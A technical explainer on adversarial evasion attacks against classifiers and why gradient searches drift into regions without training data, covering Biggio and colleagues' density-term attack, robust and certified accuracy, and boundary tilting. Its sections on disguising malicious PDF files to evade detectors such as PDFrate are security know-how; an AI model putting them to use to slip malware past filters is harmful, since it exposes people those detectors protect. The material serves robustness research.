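# Adversarial examples in regions far from the training data, and what they do to robustness measurement

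## What are evasion attacks, training support and measured robustness?

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might adjust the pixels of a photograph until an image classifier labels a dog as a truck. The altered input is an adversarial example if the change stays within stated limits. The idea is older than deep learning, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient optimisation produces such inputs effectively, against neural networks as well as simpler models. Researchers still measure robustness largely with methods derived from that one.

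A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and a gradient search can end at one of those.

### What training fixes

A two-class classifier usually computes a single number and compares it with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, cited here in a 2017 version) calls that number the discriminant function, g(x). In that paper, the classifier labels an input "malicious" when g(x) is zero or more and "legitimate" when it is negative, and a score far from zero means a confident label. With more than two classes, a network computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

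Training adjusts the parameters of g to make the expected loss small. The loss is a penalty that grows as the score points more firmly to the wrong label. If ℓ(x) stands for the average loss at input x, and p(x) for the data density (how likely inputs near x are to occur), the quantity to minimise is

R = ∫ p(x) ℓ(x) dx.

Each input's loss counts toward R in proportion to p(x). If the classifier has an average loss of 10 in a region of the input space with a total probability of one in a billion, that region adds only 0.00000001 to R. Lowering the loss on ordinary inputs by 0.001 would reduce R by about 100,000 times that amount.

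In practice nobody knows p(x), so training minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples. A region that contains none of these examples adds nothing to that average. With 50,000 training images, the expected number in the one-in-a-billion region is 0.00005.

Strictly, the support of a distribution is the set of inputs where the density is above zero. In looser use, an unsupported region is a part of the input space where p(x) is close to zero, so it contains little or no training data. Biggio and colleagues describe g in such regions as "relatively unconstrained" by risk minimisation. The formula for g still gives a value there, sometimes a large one, but no training example constrained that value.

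### A gradient attack, step by step

The perturbation set contains all the changes an attacker may make to an input. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers most often set ε to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Biggio and colleagues use a general distance measure with a maximum, d_max, which should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement.

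Given the rule, their attack on a malicious sample runs as follows.

1. Start at the sample that the attacker wants to disguise.
2. Compute the gradient of g at the current point, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and take a short step the opposite way.
3. If the step has left the perturbation set, move back to its boundary. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the score all but stops falling.

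The attacker keeps descending after g turns negative to get a confident mistake, because a sample that only just crosses the threshold is easy to catch again by shifting the threshold a little.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the image version its familiar form, projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn ∇L(xᵗ, y) ).

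Here the search increases the loss L for the true label y, which has the same purpose as lowering the score of the correct class. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Since the loss has many local maxima within the perturbation set, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from random points, 100,000 times for some images. The maxima they found were far apart but had very similar loss values, so they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher ones.

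Small steps are enough because an image has many pixel values, and the effects of changing them add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If g were linear with weights of average size 0.01, shifting every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction would change the score by about 0.96, although each value would contribute only about 0.0003 on average.

Neither the update nor the projection contains p(x). Biggio and colleagues offered a variant with an extra term that draws the search towards regions where legitimate data is dense, but the update of Mądry and colleagues has no such term.

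All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient. An attacker with what Biggio and colleagues call perfect knowledge has the trained model and can do so. NIST calls this a white-box attack, and it is mainly used to test a system against the worst case. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of classifier and how it represents inputs, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker can instead collect fresh data from the same distribution, label them (by querying the target, where it answers queries) and train a surrogate classifier, ĝ. The attacker then descends ĝ and submits the result to the real target. Success depends on ĝ resembling g at the point where the search ends, but the shared data distribution gives a reason to expect a resemblance only where there are data.

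### Robust accuracy and certificates

Ordinary accuracy, also called clean or standard accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter: a test input counts only if its label stays correct under every change in the perturbation set. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, write it for n test inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ as

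RA(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(x̃) = yᵢ for all x̃ with ‖x̃ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε ],

where f(x̃) is the label that the classifier gives to x̃, and 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. One bad point anywhere in the set is enough to lose the input.

No one can check every point, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs that survive. An attack that finds a mislabelled point proves that the input is not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since a better attack might succeed. The surviving share is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The bound can still be informative. They report that a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

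Networks trained to resist attack are far more robust than ordinarily trained ones, but their measured robustness depends on the attack used. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger one. Its top CIFAR-10 entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second entry had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but another attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 73.10%.

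A certificate is a proof that a classifier's label does not change anywhere in a stated set of inputs. To find one, a verifier typically computes a lower bound on the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest score across the whole perturbation set. If that bound is above zero, the set contains no adversarial example. Prach and Lampert work with networks whose vector of scores can never move further than the input does, so a margin of more than √2·ε at the test input is enough to prove that the label cannot change. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, also yields certificates. For general networks the exact minimum margin is intractable, so verifiers often use conservative estimates and may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified,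 is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The gap between the two bounds varies a great deal. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network they trained for certification. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69% and the verifier certified 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. However, training for certification left it with a clean accuracy of only 53.69%. A second network, trained on adversarial examples but not for certification, did better on the figures most people quote, with 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under attack. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The second network's true robust accuracy could therefore be well below 41.99%, though there is no evidence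 that it is.

### Where the data lie, and two senses of "far"

Almost no combination of 3,072 pixel values looks like a photograph, and choosing each value at random produces static. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) describes the manifold hypothesis, which "posits that real datasets lie on a low-dimensional manifold" within the high-dimensional input space. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, on which a few coordinates fix a position, as latitude and longitude do on a globe. Natural inputs are assumed to lie near a surface called the data manifold, and "off-manifold" means away from it.

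Principal component analysis gives a first measure of how few dimensions the data occupy. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, counted how many of these components it takes to describe the standard image datasets.

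| Data set | Pixel values | Components for 90% of the variance | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 86 | 153 |

In CIFAR-10, then, about 3% of the directions carry nine tenths of the variation.

Principal components are straight lines, so they overstate the dimension of curved data. A circle, for example, needs two components, although one number fixes a position on it. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) allowed for curvature by using the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, which has 150,528 values per image. They also note that the hypothesis that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface is controversial. In its favour,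 small changes of brightness or contrast turn one natural image into another, as expected on a connected surface, and random pixels rarely produce a meaningful picture.

The data is better thought of as a cloud that is broad in some directions and extremely thin in others than as a surface with nothing on either side. An ordinary classifier can evidently use signals in the thin directions that are far too faint to matter to a person. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 largest components from CIFAR-10, which left about 2% of the variance, and a standard network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it reached 39%, where guessing would give 10%.

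On that view, an input can be far from the data in two senses. One is Euclidean distance in pixel values. Random static is far from every photograph in this sense, since two random points in the space of CIFAR-10 images are on average about 22.6 apart, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attack that can change each value by up to 8/255 can move an image at most 1.74 from its starting point.

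The other sense measures distance relative to the spread of the data. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, shifting an image by 0.1 along it moves the image ten standard deviations. If that shift is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each changes by about 0.002, which is less than one brightness step and too small to see. If the data were normally distributed in that direction, the density at the shifted distance would be about 2 × 10⁻²² of its value at the centre.

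Real image sets contain directions this thin. If pixel values typically vary by about a quarter of the brightness range, the variance that Prach and Lampert found in the last 1,024 components of CIFAR-10 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.006 per direction. MNIST is more extreme, because the pixels at the border of the image are nearly always blank. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) found that the last 74 components of MNIST account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of its variance. A faint grey dot in the corner of an image is therefore a tiny change in pixel values but far larger than the data's normal variation there. Attackers can exploit such directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for photographed house numbers using only components in which the data barely vary.

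Attacks are usually limited by pixel distance, without regard to the data distribution p(x). Test inputs come from p(x), but robust accuracy treats all points in the perturbation sets around them equally, however improbable they are. This raises the question of what a robustness figure means when the attack searches outside the region where training data determined the classifier's output.

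## Why does following the gradient carry an attack away from the data?

A gradient attack can leave the data because the score it lowers depends on how the classifier labels an input, not on how likely that input is to occur. Biggio and colleagues made this argument in 2013, when many researchers thought that non-linear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace that belief to a malware detector for PDF files. Its designers had attacked it themselves, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's non-linear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that an attacker does not need to invert it, because the gradient of the classifier's score already gives the features to change. The earlier attack had failed because it suited linear classifiers.

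However, the gradient gives only the direction in which g falls fastest from the current point, and that direction may not lead towards inputs that occur in practice.

### What the score leaves out

The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the input x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

For many classifiers, a low g(x) amounts to a high estimated probability that x is legitimate. A neural network can output that probability directly. A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training samples of both classes. Its score grows with the distance from that boundary, and an S-shaped function turns the score into a probability. Either way, the estimate is of the class given the input. With L for legitimate and M for malicious, Bayes' rule gives

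P(L | x) = p(x | L) P(L) / p(x), where p(x) = p(x | L) P(L) + p(x | M) P(M).

Dividing by p(x) removes all information about how common the input is. Suppose the two classes are equally frequent, and at some point the density of legitimate inputs is 10⁻³⁰ and that of malicious inputs is 10⁻³³. The point then has a 99.9% probability of being legitimate. A second point, where the densities are 1 and 0.001, has the same probability. Minimising g therefore does not steer an attack towards the second point, although inputs like the first practically never occur.

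So even a perfect classifier would not keep an attack near the data. With a trained classifier, there is the further problem that training barely constrains g where p(x) is close to zero. Biggio, Corona and colleagues develop the argument in a 2014 book chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, where they write that the descent "may meander into unsupported regions" and get stuck on a flat part of g there. An attacker who has only a surrogate classifier may also end at a false evasion point, which the surrogate scores as legitimate but the target may still classify as malicious.

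### Which class the boundary encloses

Whether leaving the data helps the attacker depends on how the classifier labels regions without data. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional plots of g. In one plot, the decision boundary is a closed curve around the malicious samples, so the classifier labels everything outside it legitimate. An attack that crosses the curve in any direction evades detection, even if it ends far from any legitimate sample. In another plot, the closed curve surrounds the legitimate samples. Moving away from the malicious samples can then leave the attack stuck in a region where g is flat and the classifier still labels it malicious.

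A one-dimensional example shows how the stranding happens. Let the malicious training samples lie around x = 0 and the legitimate ones around x = 5, and let the score be

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 5)²) + 0.2.

An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel produces a score of this form. Each stored training sample adds a bump to g, upwards if it is malicious and downwards if it is legitimate. Here each class has one stored sample. The score is negative only between x = 3.73 and x = 6.27, so the boundary encloses the legitimate class.

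The attack starts at x = −0.5, where g is 0.979. The slope of the score is

g′(x) = −2x exp(−x²) + 2(x − 5) exp(−(x − 5)²).

At the starting point, the first term is 0.779 and the second is about −8 × 10⁻¹³. The slope is positive, so descent moves left. The legitimate samples pull the attack to the right, but about a trillion times more weakly than the malicious samples push it to the left. As x moves further left, both bumps shrink toward zero and g approaches 0.2, so g never reaches zero and the attack never evades. With steps of 0.1 and a rule that ends the search when a step lowers g by less than 0.001, the attack stops at x = −2.6, where g is 0.201.

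Starting at x = 0.5 would have worked, since the slope is negative from there to x = 5. In one dimension, there are two ways down from the malicious peak, and one leads to the legitimate samples. In a space with hundreds of dimensions there are far more, and most probably lead to neither class.

Changing the last term of g from +0.2 to −0.2 gives the other plotted case. The boundary now encloses the malicious class, between −1.27 and 1.27, and the classifier labels everything else legitimate. The slope is unchanged, so the attack follows the same path to the left, but this time it evades the classifier after moving only 0.77. It continues past the boundary because it is designed to reach the lowest score it can. Biggio and Roli contrast this with the first attacks on deep networks, which were designed to find the smallest change that altered the label and so would stop at the boundary. They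 consider minimising g within d_max a better test of security, but in this example it also carries the attack further from every training sample.

### Adding a density term

Biggio and colleagues' remedy was to reward the attack for approaching legitimate samples. Their full objective is

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k( (x − xᵢ)/h ), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where the sum runs over the n samples xᵢ that the attacker holds and the classifier labels legitimate. An attacker with perfect knowledge uses g itself in place of the surrogate ĝ. The sum is a kernel density estimate: it places a bump on each legitimate sample and averages the bumps, so that it is large where such samples are common. The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps, and λ sets how much the density counts against the score. With λ = 0 the objective is the original one.

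The kernel has the form exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), where d is a distance suited to the application. The estimate uses only legitimate samples, because staying close to malicious ones would not help the attacker. Biggio and colleagues call the extra term the mimicry component, after attacks on network intrusion detectors that disguise malicious packets as normal traffic.

The algorithm is the same projected descent as before, applied to F instead of g. At each step it computes

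∇F(x) = ∇ĝ(x) − λ ∇p̂(x | L),

where p̂ is the density estimate, and scales this vector to length one, so that every step has the same size. Some features can take only whole numbers, such as the number of times a keyword appears in a file. The attack then changes the feature that best matches the direction of descent, provided that the change lowers F.

In the one-dimensional example with the original +0.2, take a single legitimate sample at x = 5, λ = 10 and h = 25, and use squared distance. The objective becomes

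F(x) = g(x) − 10 exp(−(x − 5)²/25).

At x = −0.5 the density term adds −1.312 to the slope of 0.779. The total is −0.533, so the first step now goes right. Moving right at first makes the attack easier to detect, because g rises from 0.979 to 1.2 at x = 0. But F falls throughout, and the attack continues to x = 5, where g = −0.8.

The result depends on both λ and h. With λ = 5, the first step still goes left, and the attack stops at x = −1.25, where the two slopes cancel and g is 0.41. With λ = 10 but h = 1, the density term's slope at the starting point is about −8 × 10⁻¹², far too weak to matter. A narrow density estimate is flat away from the data for the same reason that g is. Biggio and colleagues advise choosing λ so that λ/(nh) is at least comparable to the range of g.

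The density term also has a drawback, since the attack no longer takes the steepest way down g. For both versions of the example, the table shows how far the attack must move from x = −0.5 before the classifier labels it legitimate.

| Last term of g | Inputs labelled legitimate | Plain descent | With the density term |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | Between 3.73 and 6.27 | Never evades | Evades after moving 4.23 |
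| −0.2 | Below −1.27 or above 1.27 | Evades after moving 0.77 | Evades after moving 1.77 |

When the boundary encloses the malicious class, the density term more than doubles the change required. If d_max were 1, plain descent would evade, while the attack with the density term would stop at x = 0.5, still labelled malicious. Evasion points on the left would be within the attacker's reach, but the density term would lead the search away from them because they have no data around them. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2014 chapter that the attack can miss such points, and note that this matters most when d_max is strict. An evaluator who used only the attack with the density term could therefore overestimate a classifier's robustness.

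### A "3" disguised as a "7"

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell a "3", which they treated as the malicious class, from a "7". The attacker knew the classifier perfectly and could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about as much as turning 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels, so the limit allowed 500 steps.

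With λ = 0, the score fell quickly and the classifier reliably classified the altered image as a "7", although the image only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

An attack on a linear classifier cannot get stuck for lack of a gradient. The classifier's score is g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds a weight for each feature, so the gradient is w at every point. Descent therefore lowers the score at the same rate however far the attack is from the data. In this experiment the attack left the data and still succeeded, and the density term only slowed it down, as Biggio and colleagues point out. The experiment illustrates the attack on a single digit and gives no success rate.

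### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues did measure success rates in their test on PDF malware. They took 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and split them at random into training and test sets of 500 files each. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. Each feature was the number of times, capped at 100, that one of about 100 structural keywords occurred in the file.

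The attack could only increase keyword counts, because removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file. Adding one is easy, since the format lets a user append a new version of the document to the old one. The number of keywords the attack could add, d_max, went up to 50. For each classifier, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed.

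Without the density term, 5 to 10 added keywords were enough to evade the linear SVMs almost every time. Since the gradient of a linear score is constant, the attack raised the count with the most favourable weight, usually that of the keyword "/Linearized", until it reached the cap, and then moved on to the next. SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust still, but this was because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. It had little to do with their ability to recognise malware.

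The flatness follows from the formula for these networks. They had one hidden layer, and each unit, including the output, passed its input through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The gradient of an output g contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at g = 0.5, where the output favors neither class, and about 0.001 at g = 0.999. Similar factors from the hidden units can shrink the gradient further. The algorithm can still move, because its steps have a fixed length, but each step changes F so little that the stopping rule ends the search.

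With λ = 500, the linear SVMs became harder to evade, because the attack took a less direct route and needed more additions. The RBF SVMs became easier to evade when the attacker had perfect knowledge. The neural networks lost much of their apparent robustness, because the density term gave F a slope where g was flat. Evasion points had already been within reach without the density term, so this is an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking.

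Biggio and colleagues also recommended the density term for attackers with limited knowledge, because a surrogate should resemble its target best where there are data. The evidence for this is weaker. They trained surrogates on only 100 files, labelled by the target classifier, and plain descent on these surrogates succeeded only slightly less often than descent on the target itself, so errors in the surrogate evidently did little to hinder the attack. In the 2014 chapter, which reports the SVM results again, the density term brought no significant improvement against the RBF SVM under limited knowledge. It did help against neural networks in that setting, but possibly by moving the attack out of flat regions rather than by avoiding false evasion points.

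These are small, old models, with about 100 input features and 500 training files. Their error rates don't tell us what to expect from a modern image classifier, and a modern network may not be flat in the same places. The argument about the objective still applies, because the loss that current attacks maximise has no density term either.

### Less like one class is not more like the other

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, examined the stranding more systematically, using SVMs with RBF kernels. Such an SVM has the score

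g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are the stored training samples, called support vectors, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class, and αᵢ is a learned weight. A larger γ makes the bumps narrower. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Han and Rubinstein trained one SVM with γ = 100 and another with γ = 10,000. Both classified every test sample correctly. Two attacks that reached the boundary of the first classifier either moved away from the boundary of the second or took many more steps to reach it. The descent had made the samples less similar to their own class without making them more similar to the other.

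The change was abrupt on MNIST. The table shows SVMs trained to separate "1" from "2", and attacks that try to get a "1" labelled as a "2" within 30 steps. The last column gives the share of support vectors that have a support vector of the opposite class within a distance of 2/√γ.

| γ | Test accuracy | Attack success | Support vectors with an opposite neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
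| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 68.4% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The attack went from always succeeding to rarely succeeding, while accuracy hardly changed. The last column tracks this fall closely, which supports Han and Rubinstein's geometric explanation that when the bumps are narrow compared with the distance between the classes, the attack gets trapped in the gap. The one-dimensional example has the same geometry, because γ is 1, so 2/√γ is 2, and the two support vectors are 5 apart.

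Plain gradient descent can have a low success rate even when evasion points exist. For SVMs trained on all ten digits with γ = 0.5, it succeeded on about 24% of test images. Han and Rubinstein then followed the gradient of a different quantity, the current class's score divided by the runner-up's. Lowering both scores in proportion leaves this ratio unchanged, so the attack has to lower the current class's score relative to the runner-up's. It succeeded on 100% of the images it tried, with an average change about the same size as plain descent's.

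The ratio needs no density estimate because the runner-up's score gives the direction. But it works reliably only when that score is positive. On a second set of digits, where the runner-up's score was always negative, success rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%.

### How close to the data the density term keeps an attack

The density term rewards density but doesn't require it, so the attack can still give up density for a lower score. Šrndić and Laskov found this in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* when they used the attack against PDFrate, a public service for detecting malicious PDF files. PDFrate took a vote among 1,000 decision trees, which gave no gradient to follow, so they attacked an SVM surrogate and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate. They knew how to influence 68 of PDFrate's 202 features.

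Before the attack, PDFrate gave 97 of Šrndić and Laskov's 100 malicious files a score of 100%. Afterwards the median score was between 29% and 34%, depending on whether the attacker had PDFrate's training data. So the attack worked on a deployed system that Šrndić and Laskov had not trained. However, they did not report results for plain gradient descent, so their result does not show how much the density term contributed.

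Šrndić and Laskov recorded one PDF file for which the attack's solution included values no file can have. The size went from 2,726 bytes to −426,760 bytes, and the PDF version number became −4. Other features moved towards normal values, with more pages, fonts and images and less JavaScript. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the descent on the classifier's score had caused the impossible values. Their software ignored these values when it built the actual file, which came to 26,782 bytes.

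In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) checked more directly whether the attack files resembled harmless ones. They reproduced the attack and found that a single SVM gave the files an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious. They then trained 100 SVMs, each on a small random subset of the features, and counted a file as uncertain if between 25% and 75% of the SVMs called it malicious. Only 7 of 100 harmless files were uncertain, compared with 97 of 100 attack files in one version of the attack and 92 of 100 in the other.

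If the attack files had lain among the harmless ones, the group of SVMs should have voted similarly on both. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that a file can fool a single SVM by imitating the legitimate class on only some of its features. The attack did not target the group, so the result is better evidence of where these files lay than of how secure the group would be against an attack that did.

Later attacks on images replace the kernel estimate with a generative model trained to produce realistic images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, describes a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that draws adversarial examples from a product of two distributions, one favouring images that the classifier assigns to the target class and the other favouring images that keep the meaning of the original. The negative logarithm of this product is a classifier loss minus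 a log-density, the same structure as F. In practice, generative models usually give only a lower bound on the log-density, as *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) explains.

The two density terms have different effects, though. Biggio and colleagues' term draws a malicious sample towards the class it is meant to imitate, which is why the "3" came to look partly like a "7". Zhang and colleagues' term would instead keep the image recognisable as a "3" while the classifier labels it a "7".

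## What determines a classifier's output where it has seen no data?

When an attack moves an input far from the training data, the classifier still computes a score, even though no training example constrained it there. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, this score is easy to predict, because each training sample's contribution to g shrinks toward zero with distance and g approaches a constant. Neural networks lack these local contributions, and their output far from the data depends partly on their random initial weights and partly on how their layers extrapolate what they learned.

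### Weights that training never changes

The first layer of a network multiplies the input by weights. Take one neuron with weight vector w, which computes w·x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on a training input xᵢ with respect to w is some number times xᵢ itself. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this gradient at each step, so after any number of steps

w = w₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ xᵢ,

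where w₀ holds the random starting weights and the numbers aᵢ depend on the course of training. Now take a direction v at right angles to every training input. Since v·xᵢ = 0 for all i, it follows that v·w = v·w₀. The weight in that direction keeps its random starting value, however long training runs. A pixel that is black in every training image is the simplest case: its value is always zero, so its weight never receives an update.

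A linear classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates, but the data are zero in all except the first, where one class is at +30 and the other at −30. If each starting weight is drawn with variance 1/1,000, a common choice, the 999 weights on the other coordinates are each about 0.03 in size but together form a vector of length about 1. Training doesn't change them, and it brings the first weight to, say, 0.2. The score at +30 is then 0.2 × 30 = 6, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.75%. Further training would change little, because the loss is already close to zero.

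An attacker who moves along the data axis has to cover 30 units to change the label. But the shortest route to a linear boundary runs along w, and its length is the score divided by the length of w:

6 / √(0.2² + 1²) ≈ 5.9.

This change moves the input only 1.15 units along the first coordinate, from 30 to about 28.8. It moves the input 5.77 units in the empty coordinates, each of which changes by about 0.18. The altered input is still close to its own class and far from the other. A random change of the same length would typically shift the score by only about 0.19, so the classifier would look stable in a test with random noise.

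Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

where the sum runs over m neurons and the sign of N gives the label. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a neuron is active when its input wᵢ·x is zero or more. Melamed and colleagues train the weights wᵢ and keep the output weights uᵢ fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. They assume that all the data lie in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ dimensions empty. Every neuron then keeps its starting weights in the empty dimensions. At any point of the data subspace where k neurons are active, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

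√( kℓ / (2md) ),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are empty, the bound is 0.47. It does not shrink as d grows, whereas the length of a typical input grows like √d.

A steep gradient does not prove that the label will change further on, since neurons switch on and off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation explicitly. They combine the neurons' weights in the empty dimensions, with signs chosen to raise the input of neurons that favour the other label and lower the input of neurons that favour the current one. This changes the label of an input x₀ at a length of at most

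8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons that favour the other label. Apart from its sign and length, the perturbation is the same for every input in the data subspace.

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons with the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a technical limitation of their proof. The constant in the bound is also large. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′ and 90% of the dimensions are empty, the bound is about 48 times the output. For an output of 6 that is 286, while no CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 is longer than 55.4. The theorem supports the mechanism in very high dimensions, but it gives no useful figure for an actual image classifier.

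If leftover starting weights cause the problem, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient out of the subspace is at most β√(2kℓ/m). In the linear example, dividing the starting weights by ten increases the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label from 5.9 to 26.8, and the new perturbation lies mostly along the data axis.

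Weight decay has a similar effect. It adds a penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Training offsets this shrinkage for weights that affect the fit to the data, but weights in empty directions only shrink. Those starting weights become negligible only if training runs long enough. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which are typical, about 61% of the starting weight remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000.

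Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to their 32 largest principal components. They attacked 200 points in three ways. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, the attack needed larger changes when it could move points only in the empty directions or in any direction. When it had to stay within the 32 dimensions of the data, the starting weights made little difference to the size of the change it needed.

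### Directions that the data barely use

Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction. Even the third of CIFAR-10's principal components with the least variance holds a little of the total, so training does adjust the weights there. Tanay and Griffin showed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that a linear classifier can put large weights on such directions with almost no effect on its accuracy.

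Suppose that the data are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in a direction that separates the classes and s in a second, thin direction. Tilting the boundary means turning its weight vector towards the thin direction. If the angle goes from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of inputs that change label is

(1/π) [ arctan(s tan θ₂) − arctan(s tan θ₁) ].

With s = 0.001, Tanay and Griffin rotate the weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the main direction. Only 0.2% of inputs change label, but the distance to the boundary changes far more. A point one unit from the centre along the main direction is cos θ from the boundary, where θ is the weight vector's angle, so its distance falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest path to the boundary is now almost entirely in the thin direction, where 0.15 units is about 150 standard deviations of the data.

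This shows that tilted boundaries are possible, but not that training produces them. Tanay and Griffin looked for them in linear SVMs trained to separate a "3" from a "7" in MNIST, with seven levels of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Under the strongest regularisation, the weight vector pointed within about 4° of the line between the average "3" and the average "7". Under the weakest, it was about 83° from that line, tilted mostly towards components of low variance. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. As regularisation weakened further, training error approached zero while test error rose, so the extra tilt came from overfitting.

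However, the weights never turned towards directions in which the data had no variance. A linear SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training samples, with no random starting weights left in it, so it has no component in those directions. Boundary tilting is therefore a separate mechanism from the one Melamed and colleagues describe. It requires some variance, because the tilt has to improve the training objective.

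Whitening, a common way of preparing data, can make the tilt much worse. It rescales the principal components to have equal variance, which greatly magnifies the directions in which the data vary least. When Tanay and Griffin whitened the digits before training the SVM, its test error was still only 1.5%. But its weights fell mainly on components whose tiny variance came from rounding errors, and a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel distance, far too small for an image file to store, was enough to flip a label. Even random changes affected this classifier.

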